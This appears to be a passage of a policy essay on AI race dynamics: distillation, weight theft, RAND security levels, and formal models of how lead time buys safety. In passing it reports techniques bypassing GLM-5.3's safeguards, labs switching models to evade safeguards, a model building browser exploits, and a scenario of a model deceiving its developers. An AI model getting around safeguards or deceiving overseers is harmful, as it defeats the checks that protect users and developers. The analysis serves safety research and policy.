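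Epoch AI's best guess, from patchy evidence, is that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. Among smaller models trained on R1's answers, the one with 32 billion parameters (the individual weights) scored 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, against 71.5% for R1 itself. The one with 1.5 billion parameters lost most of R1's ability on the test, scoring 33.8%.

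Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude, or about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, the 150,000 from the February statement would come to a little over 1 billion tokens, too few to explain much of DeepSeek's progress. The 12.1 million from July would come to over 90 billion, which could matter a great deal.

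A developer that trains its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, still has most of the training left to do. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, explains in *How distillation is used today* that copied answers are most useful at the start, for example when a model moves into a new field of physics. The developer then has to spend a long time filtering data and doing reinforcement learning. This later work contributes more to the final result than it used to, so Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. Answers from the strongest model are also often not the best ones to train on.

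Lambert also doubts that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had any effect on Kimi K3, because of the timing. But the security agencies claim in their advisory that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3. Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign is mostly about its Opus models, which fits Lambert's account better.

A follower can also use a stronger model to help develop its own. Anthropic reports that Alibaba had Claude help build its training infrastructure and research the design of its models. In that work, Claude served more as a research assistant than as a source of training data. This use seems likely to grow as models get better at AI research.

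### Stolen code and designs

A thief who takes training code or internal research notes gets the recipe for building a model, including parts that nobody could learn by questioning the model. Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4's weights would be of little use without the recipe. Unlike weights alone, the recipe also helps the thief build the next model, but following it takes data and a great many chips.

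The clearest criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while setting up a company in China. The documents described how to build and run a supercomputer for AI, not how to train a particular model. It is unclear whether they helped any Chinese developer move faster.

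In other cases, even if an employee took secrets, it is less clear whether a rival gained from them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets.

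Some thefts stay hidden for a long time. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and took details about its technology, but the public didn't find out until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. There have therefore probably been many more thefts than the ones we know about.

None of these cases tells you how many months a stolen design is worth. For that, the best-studied theft is 80 years old.

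Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. A younger physicist, Theodore Hall, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American one. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress concluded that espionage had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in the standard account, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that it saved one to two years.

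Spying didn't save the Soviet Union more time because the design was only part of the problem. The country had very little uranium in 1945, and spies couldn't supply it. It also needed mines, reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work, estimated that the roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide that Soviet teams found in Germany had saved a year, about as much as the low estimate for all the spying. Soviet scientists also rechecked the stolen information, partly because it could have been a trick.

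If the Soviet Union needed four years from the summer of 1945 with spies and would have needed five to six without them, espionage saved between a fifth and a third of the time. In the running example, a leak in month 6 has to save three-eighths of the rival's remaining time for it to catch up. With a theft on the Soviet scale, the rival would finish between month 22 and month 25, so it would still lose, though perhaps by only a month.

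A developer with a smaller margin would not be so lucky. The nuclear comparison may also make the defender's position look stronger than it is. Chips are the equivalent of uranium, but a rival can rent chips in another country, and it can copy software perfectly, which nobody can do with a reactor.

### Stolen weights

A thief who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do on the day of the theft. The thief skips the training run, which is the most expensive step, and can remove the developer's safeguards. The thief still needs chips to run the model and doesn't automatically learn how to make a better one. If the leader keeps improving its models, the stolen copy goes out of date.

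Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. The best-known leak involved a weaker model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. Within days, hobbyists had the smallest version running on laptops. A frontier model is far too large to run on a laptop, so a thief with few chips could run only a few copies, slowly.

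In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-2 is much more capable than China's own models and has roughly tripled the pace of research at OpenBrain, the fictional American company that built it. China's leading developer uses the copy to speed up its own research, but it has fewer chips and doesn't overtake OpenBrain. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that a newer model is deceiving them. The main argument against stopping is that China is only about two months behind.

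This is a forecast in story form, not evidence that such a theft will happen, but it describes a case that the simple condition misses. The stolen model isn't the finished system, and the thief never takes the lead. The theft still does harm because it shrinks the careful side's lead until that side no longer dares to use it.

### Harm without winning

A reckless rival can hurt people even while trailing the leader, if it builds a model capable enough to be dangerous and then releases it or loses control of it. The leader reaches that level of capability earlier, and the lag between them is the time everyone else has to prepare.

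Researchers have measured one example in computer security. When developers fix a flaw in a program, they often publish the fix before most users receive it. Attackers can work out the flaw by studying the fix, which used to take a lot of skill. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave this task to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August.

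GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26. Each time, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The fastest attack took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, interrupted the work, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

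The experiment has limits. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on setting up a realistic test and on early trials, so a beginner would pay far more than the roughly $1,000 in computing that each attack cost. About the same sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. Still, Firefox has some 200 million users, and the model behind the attacks is only about six months behind the most advanced models.

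Anthropic had tried to use its lead to prepare. In April it withheld Mythos Preview, its first model with comparable skills, from general release and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The head start lasted about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with their findings.

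Z.ai planned to delay for only two weeks to do safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once anyone can download a model, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

Anthropic reports that before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it ran a campaign to distill hacking skills from American models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to another American company's best model, using an older Claude model to grade the answers. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, and nobody outside Z.ai can say how much of the model's hacking ability came from each method.

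Anthropic's own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it was trained on hardly mention those subjects, because it picks up general reasoning. It does not acquire the frontier model's safeguards. A developer that blocks only the dangerous questions will therefore still leak some dangerous abilities.

### When the rival depends on the leader

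A follower that gets its progress from the leader would slow down if the leader did. This makes the usual argument for racing, that the leader can't slow down because the follower would overtake it, look odd. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, points out that the people who warn that China might overtake are sometimes the same people who complain that Chinese models are copies of American ones.

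The rival in the example finishes in month 18 because a leak halved its remaining 24 months. Suppose the leak was a steady supply of the careful developer's outputs, rather than a single theft, and that it doubles the rival's speed only while it lasts. If the developer cuts off the supply in month 6, the rival finishes in month 30 instead, and the developer wins by nine months without working any faster.

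A leader gains nothing by racing against a fully dependent follower. If the rival is always six months behind, speeding up gets both to advanced AI sooner but leaves the lead at six months, which is still too short for nine months of safety work. Arbel and Tokson say that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it. They are right about the timing, but whether the gap also narrows depends on how much the follower copies and how much it could do alone.

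People who agree that distillation happens disagree widely about how much stopping it would slow the rival. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, holds that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in export controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that losing access to frontier models would not greatly hamper Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, because big technology companies have plenty of their own data. If that setback delayed the rival by three months, the rival would finish in month 21 instead of month 18 and tie with the careful developer.

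Distillation alone seems more likely to have the smaller effect. Lambert's description of the training process supports this, as does Epoch AI's estimate that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it. *America First* admits that its own evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones, which would settle the matter. Until someone does, a developer that claims a rival is both copying it and about to overtake it should have to explain how the rival would get ahead.

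A copycat can catch up to the leader's last released model even if the leader stops, and by then it may have learned enough to continue alone. It might also steal what it can't distill. This is a reason to distinguish between slowing releases and slowing development. Holding back a release gives copycats less to distill but leaves a more capable model inside the company for a thief to take. Holding back development leaves less to steal but gives up some of the lead.

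But one careful company can't do much of this by itself. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, Z.ai's employees moved to a competitor's model, specifically because they judged its safeguards to be weaker. A follower can keep up with whichever leader is easiest to copy.

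## Keeping the lead from leaking

A careful developer can limit what it publishes, whom it lets in, who can access its weights and how it releases its models, but these measures slow its own work. A developer that guards everything as tightly as it can might therefore lose a race it would otherwise have won.

### What to publish

In 2017, when the leading AI companies still published much of their research, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* analyzed how different kinds of openness would affect a race.

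Publishing scientific results and source code does the most damage to a lead. Once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. The more competitors there are, the more likely one of them will go ahead without any safety work. In such a close race, the leader has no time to pause, and it would lose its lead if it used a safe system that performed worse, for example one that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With a bigger lead, it could use the slow system for a while and spend that time trying to get others to agree on limits.

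Openness probably also speeds up AI development as a whole, which leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom thinks this effect is modest. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might even welcome the speedup, since almost 1% of them die each year and advanced AI might save some.

Bostrom calls openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers find it easier to fool themselves about how safe a system is than about how capable it is, because they get much more feedback about capability. Outside critics can correct this. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it, although they may care less than the staff of an unusually careful developer. Publishing safety methods also makes it easier for the reckless rival to be careful, which matters a great deal if the rival wins.

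Safety methods often also reveal how to make models more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and the same method made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A developer should therefore consider how much each safety paper would help a rival build a stronger model.

Bostrom also favors openness about a project's goals and who controls it. Rivals that expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners, which in the formal models means lower enmity. Companies could make a promise to share the benefits more believable by owning stock in each other or doing research together.

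Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found in their model that it can also make a close race worse.

If advanced AI is far off, a result published today will have spread widely by the final stage of the race anyway, so a developer could publish openly at first and stop later. But then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share. This argument for early openness was stronger in 2017 than it is now. Followers are about six months behind, so a training method published today could still help them in the final stage if that comes within a year or so.

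### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows research. Colleagues who can't discuss their work repeat each other's mistakes, and good researchers prefer employers that let them publish. At Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, insisted on a regular colloquium where they could discuss the whole project, because he thought the bomb would take longer without it. The scientists cleared to attend included Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

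Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a developer is wrong about its own safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies and found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Its graders had to work from public documents and the companies' own survey answers.

Rivals that can't see what a developer is doing may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles. They also can't check whether the developer is keeping an agreement.

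Finally, secrecy could help a few people take power if they control a system and only they know what it can do. Bostrom counts reducing this risk as a real benefit of openness, though he thinks openness could also increase it. If the last step to advanced AI is a single clever idea, publishing everything else gives any small group a chance to find it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose AI can automate research adopt internal controls strict enough to restrain even their own chief executive. Such controls would be most useful in a secretive company, but that is also where outsiders would have the most trouble checking that they exist.

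A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by letting in a few outsiders instead of publishing. Anthropic committed in 2026 to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them more access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. Each evaluator adds some risk of a leak, but can learn a lot about a model without being able to copy its weights.

### Guarding the weights

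The research institute RAND interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard guide to protecting model weights. It focuses on weights partly because they are easier to protect than ideas. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a thief needs time to move them, while an engineer can memorize the model's design and leave with it.

RAND found 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and an armed break-in. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

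| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once | Multifactor login, limits on who can see sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
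| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations, of which the top countries can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

One way these measures delay a thief is by limiting how fast data can leave a data center. If the only connection out carries one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model takes about six months to transfer. In the running example, a thief who starts in month 12 would not have the whole model until month 18. Instead of being ready in month 14, the rival would be ready in month 20, one month before the careful developer.

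But the model's answers to customers also have to leave the data center, and a hacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in them. One defense is to check that the answers are the ones the model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such a check, meant to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs a similar check on the answers it sends to customers.

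RAND's experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no defense could seriously hinder a top state that really wanted the weights. Some said weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts access to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or impractical. RAND warned that SL4 reduces productivity much more than SL3 does, and that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

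The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the AI companies, is trying to make SL5 achievable. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It puts all development on a network with no outside connection. The model weights stay in enclaves, each inside a single building, and staff move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. Training one model across several data centers may be impossible under these rules. Staff with the most access go through interviews and reference checks and work in pairs, but the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

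The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In the example, the developer would have to decide by month 6 if it wanted its finished model protected in month 12. It would also have to start on the buildings and chips years earlier, when it might not know whether it will need them.

### How secure the leading developers are

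Anthropic protects its most capable models with its own standard, ASL-3. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ASL-3 covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that target the company with new methods. Anthropic thinks the whole industry should reach roughly SL4 once AI can automate research, but it won't commit to reaching that level itself if its competitors don't.

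Google DeepMind's target is lower. In April 2026 it set "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse, which is RAND's second level plus extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and outside testing, but names no RAND level. Some other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

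Outsiders put the leading companies at about SL3. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at about the same level. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. None of these estimates is a published audit, but they agree with each other and with what the companies say they are aiming for.

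AI companies have hired from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, and by October 2026 it had built prototypes of isolated working environments. However, it thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. If both judgments are right, the models most worth stealing could exist before the protection they need.

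A careful developer should therefore assume that a rival backed by a major state can steal its weights if that state makes the theft a priority. A rival without such help probably can't. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is only slightly reassuring, because many of RAND's government experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How to release models

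A developer earns no money from a model it keeps to itself. If it sells access, it can make distillation harder by showing customers the model's answers but not its reasoning, or by serving a small group of known customers first.

Limiting how many queries each account can make, as RAND recommends, works badly against a distiller with many accounts. The accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could exceed. The developer has to look for patterns across accounts instead, such as shared payment details, thousands of similar prompts, or hundreds of accounts that switch to a new model on the same day. The more strictly it acts on these patterns, the more honest customers it will block by mistake.

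A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but there is a serious case for open-weight models. Outside researchers can study how these models work inside, which they mostly can't do through a chat window. Users can run an open-weight model privately, and nobody can cut them off. Losing access is a real risk, since the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June 2026, as the Future of Life Institute notes. Open weights also keep a few companies from controlling technology that everyone depends on. Elon Musk gave this reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best defense against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible. The debate continues, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, discuss an open letter from summer 2026 on the importance of open-weight models.

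In answer to Musk, Bostrom argues that many AI systems don't automatically keep each other in check. Copies of one design may all have the same flaw. Wide access also helps attackers, who may need to succeed only once.

Much of this disagreement is about frontier models. When a careful developer publishes a model's weights, the lead it gives up is roughly the time until somebody else would have published an equally good model. If the model is four months ahead of the best open one, publishing it can help a rival catch up by as much as four months. Publishing a model no better than existing open ones gives up almost no lead, and researchers and users get most of the benefits. The developer should still check the model for abilities that existing open models lack, such as help with biological weapons.

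### Ranking the measures

To compare measures, a developer can estimate how many months of lead each one protects for every month of work it costs:

value = (p₀ − p₁) × L / w.

Here p₀ is the chance of a leak without the measure, p₁ is the chance with it, L is how many months of lead the developer would lose in a leak, and w is how many months the measure delays the developer. In the running example, a theft of the finished model makes the rival ready in month 14 instead of month 30, so L is 16. The other numbers below are invented for illustration.

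| Measure | Chance of leak | L | Months protected | w | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block distillers | 90% → 50% | 3 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Isolate the weights (about SL4) | 40% → 10% | 16 | 4.8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Stop publishing training methods | 100% → 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go from SL4 to SL5 | 10% → 2% | 16 | 1.3 | 4 | 0.3 |

On these numbers, the developer should block distillers and isolate the weights, and could reasonably either publish or not. SL5 looks like a waste because it uses up three times as much lead as it protects.

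But the ratio wrongly treats every month of lead as equally valuable. The developer in the example has nine months to spare. Isolating its weights and then moving to SL5 would use up six of them, so it would finish in month 27, still three months ahead of the rival. If being first is all that matters, spare months are worth little, and giving them up to cut the risk of theft from 10% to 2% may be a very good trade. But the estimate of the rival may be wrong, or something else may leak. If distillation saves the rival three months, the two tie. Measures that cause little delay should therefore come first, and SL5 makes sense only for a developer that is confident of a long lead.

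The delay, w, is the easiest of these numbers to measure. If security rules slow all work by 10%, a project that would have taken 18 months takes 20, so w is two months. Anthropic built its isolated prototypes mainly to test how much they would reduce productivity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research environments caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. OpenAI took those measures mainly to contain its own models, but isolating workloads and watching the network would also hinder a thief.

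### How to tell that protection is failing

A developer may learn of a small security failure before a large one. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Using a model gives an intruder much less than having its weights, but unauthorized use shows that the developer doesn't fully control who has access.

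The rival's progress can also suggest a leak. Its models might improve faster than its chips, staff and published research can explain, or it might adopt a method the developer never published. Its model might repeat an invented fact the developer planted in its own model's answers. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, since researchers often have the same idea at the same time and AI-written text spreads across the internet. An unexplained jump in the rival's models right after a known break-in would be much stronger evidence.

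A company's security staff can watch for unusually large data transfers and set out decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. A lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing has leaked, because skilled state hackers often stay undetected for years.

The most informative test is to hire experts to try to steal the weights, a test RAND includes from SL4 upward. The developer learns how long the theft takes and whether anyone notices. If the experts steal the weights undetected, the developer should plan as if the rival could have the finished model within d months, instead of relying on its estimate of how long the rival needs on its own.

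## How much safety a lead buys

So far, the careful developer in the example has done either all nine months of its safety work or none of it. But if a leak cuts its lead to six months, it could do six months of the work, stay just ahead and accept the remaining danger. How much safety it gives up depends on how close the rival is and how much each side minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this choice with a simple formal model that several later ones build on.

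### A race with one decision

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). These small letters are levels on a scale, not the months C and S from earlier. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

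A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues later adopted the same payoffs.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 4, two teams usually differ by more than 1, so recklessness rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, any team can overtake any other by being reckless enough.

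Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know and is easiest to derive for two teams.

Suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both then choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team gets s from its own win instead of s(1 − e) from its rival's. But it would have won half the races anyway, and in those the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. Cutting safety stops paying when the gain, s × e × ε/µ, equals the loss, ε/2. This gives

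s = µ / (2e), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety. Suppose every team's safety level is k times its capability. Its score then rises by only 1 − k for each unit of capability, so a team that lowers its safety by ε can overtake a rival up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. Its chance of winning rises by ε/(µ(1 − k)), and each extra win is again worth s × e. The loss is ε × c/µ, because c/µ is the chance that the team would have won anyway. The two are equal when k = 1/(1 + e), so

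s = c / (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's level is s, the second team gets about s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. It therefore holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

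The leader picks the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake, which is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model adds luck to this one, get the same result when luck plays no part. They also give the second team's safety level as (1 − e) times the leader's.

### The price of a leak

When capabilities are public, the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the margin Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. Suppose a leak cuts the margin from 0.8 to 0.2. If e = 1, the risk rises from 20% to 80%. If e = 0.5, it rises from zero to 60%. At the lower enmity, losing the first 0.3 of margin adds no risk, because the margin is still at least as large as the enmity. Each further 0.1 lost adds 20 percentage points of risk, compared with 10 points at e = 1.

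The running example can be put on the same scale. The careful developer needs nine months of safety work to go from no safety to complete safety. If each month adds the same amount of safety (a crude assumption), one unit on the scale is nine months, and the margin is the lead in months divided by nine.

| Leak | Month in which the rival could be ready | Lead in months | Margin Δ | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
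|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 18 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Saves a quarter of the rival's remaining time in month 6 | 24 | 12 | 1.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Saves half of it in month 6 | 18 | 6 | 0.67 | 33% | 0% |
| Theft of the finished model in month 12 | 14 | 2 | 0.22 | 78% | 56% |

At e = 1, the careful developer spends exactly its lead on safety and finishes just before the rival could. At e = 0.5, it can do twice as much safety work, because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster and does some of its own.

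The e = 1 column applies to a truly reckless rival, whatever its actual enmity. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger sees no reason to take precautions, so it will be ready as early as it can. The leader then stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than Δ, as at e = 1.

This also gives a better measure of the value of lead time than the ratio in the last section, which treated all months as equally valuable. Against a reckless rival, each month of lead up to the ninth lowers the risk of disaster by about 11 percentage points, and further months are useful only as insurance. In the invented numbers, moving to SL5 took four months and cut the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. A theft raises the risk of disaster from zero to 78%, so the move removes about six percentage points of risk. The developer's lead would still be well over nine months afterwards, so the delay adds no risk.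 If the developer had started with a lead of nine months, the delay alone would have added 44 points.

A false report of a leak can do as much harm as a real leak, because the leader chooses its level of safety based on the margin it thinks it has. If e = 1 and the leader wrongly believes that a leak has cut its margin from 0.8 to 0.2, it lowers its safety to 0.2, which creates an 80% risk of disaster.

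An unnoticed leak works differently. The leader stays at 0.8, and a rival that knows this can win with a safety level just under 0.6. The risk is then about 40%, half of what it would be if the leader had found out and reacted. (With a reckless thief that takes no precautions at all, the unnoticed leak is the worse one, because disaster is certain.)

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The formulas also give the risk averaged over the teams' possible capabilities. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the average risk is 1/2.

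If each team knows only its own capability, the average risk is 2/3. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3. Its safety level is half its capability, so it averages 1/3. If all capabilities are public, the average risk is also 2/3, because the leader's safety level equals its margin over the other team, and the margin between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/3.

Other values of µ and e change the order of the last two cases, but total ignorance remains the safest.

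| µ | e | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. If all capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close, even if both are very strong. As skill matters more (higher µ), the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Secrecy is therefore safer when µ is high, and openness can be safer when both µ and enmity are low.

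In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were effectively in the state of ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. This is much less true in 2026, when companies can follow each other's progress on shared benchmarks to within a few months. If the model is right, this knowledge, which can't be erased, has moved the field towards a more dangerous case.

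More competitors usually raise the risk. At µ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 50% to 80% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to 83% in the other two cases. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

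### What the leader's margin leaves out

When capabilities are public, the weaker team in this model never wins. It endangers others only by frightening the leader into cutting safety. The Manhattan Project partly fits this pattern. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay. They attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about German progress. That uncertainty explains the hurry of the early years better than the first test, which took place after Germany had surrendered.

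But a weak rival can also win by luck. The safety of its own system then matters, and you can't infer that from the leader's margin. Being ahead may also be worth less than the model assumes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies competing for commercial leadership, and a company with a full year's head start over two equal rivals wins only 55% of the time. Gan's numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and customers in this market can still switch to a later model.

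The teams in Armstrong's model also make only one decision each. They have no chance to wait and see whether a system becomes safer, or to try again after a risky attempt fails. A follower with these options behaves quite differently.

### A follower that can gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states over many rounds. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every round. Each can see the other's level.

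In each round, a state can wait or deploy the strongest version of the technology it can build. From level 2 up, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hits both sides. The strongest version is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

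If both states deploy in the same round, the one with the stronger version goes first, and the other gets its chance only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If their versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides who goes first.

Stafford and colleagues set the payoffs at 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where e is enmity. They assume that e is below 1. These are Armstrong's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same thing in both models.

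A simplified version with a single attempt shows how the follower decides. Suppose the attempt wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability q, and otherwise leaves the race as it was. A follower that is certain to lose if it waits gets −e by waiting. By trying, it gets −q − (1 − p − q)e. Trying is better if

e(p + q) > q.

A follower that has drawn level with the leader is in a different position. It can expect to win half the time by waiting, so waiting costs it only e/2. Trying is then better only if

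e(p + q) > 2q.

With the same chances of winning and of disaster, enmity has to be twice as high before an equal rival will gamble. The table shows three followers with an enmity of 0.4.

| Follower | Chance the attempt wins | Chance of disaster | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessly behind | 2% | 10% | −0.40 | −0.45 | Waits |
| Behind but capable | 30% | 10% | −0.40 | −0.34 | Gambles |
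| Level with the leader | 30% | 10% | −0.20 | −0.22 | Waits |

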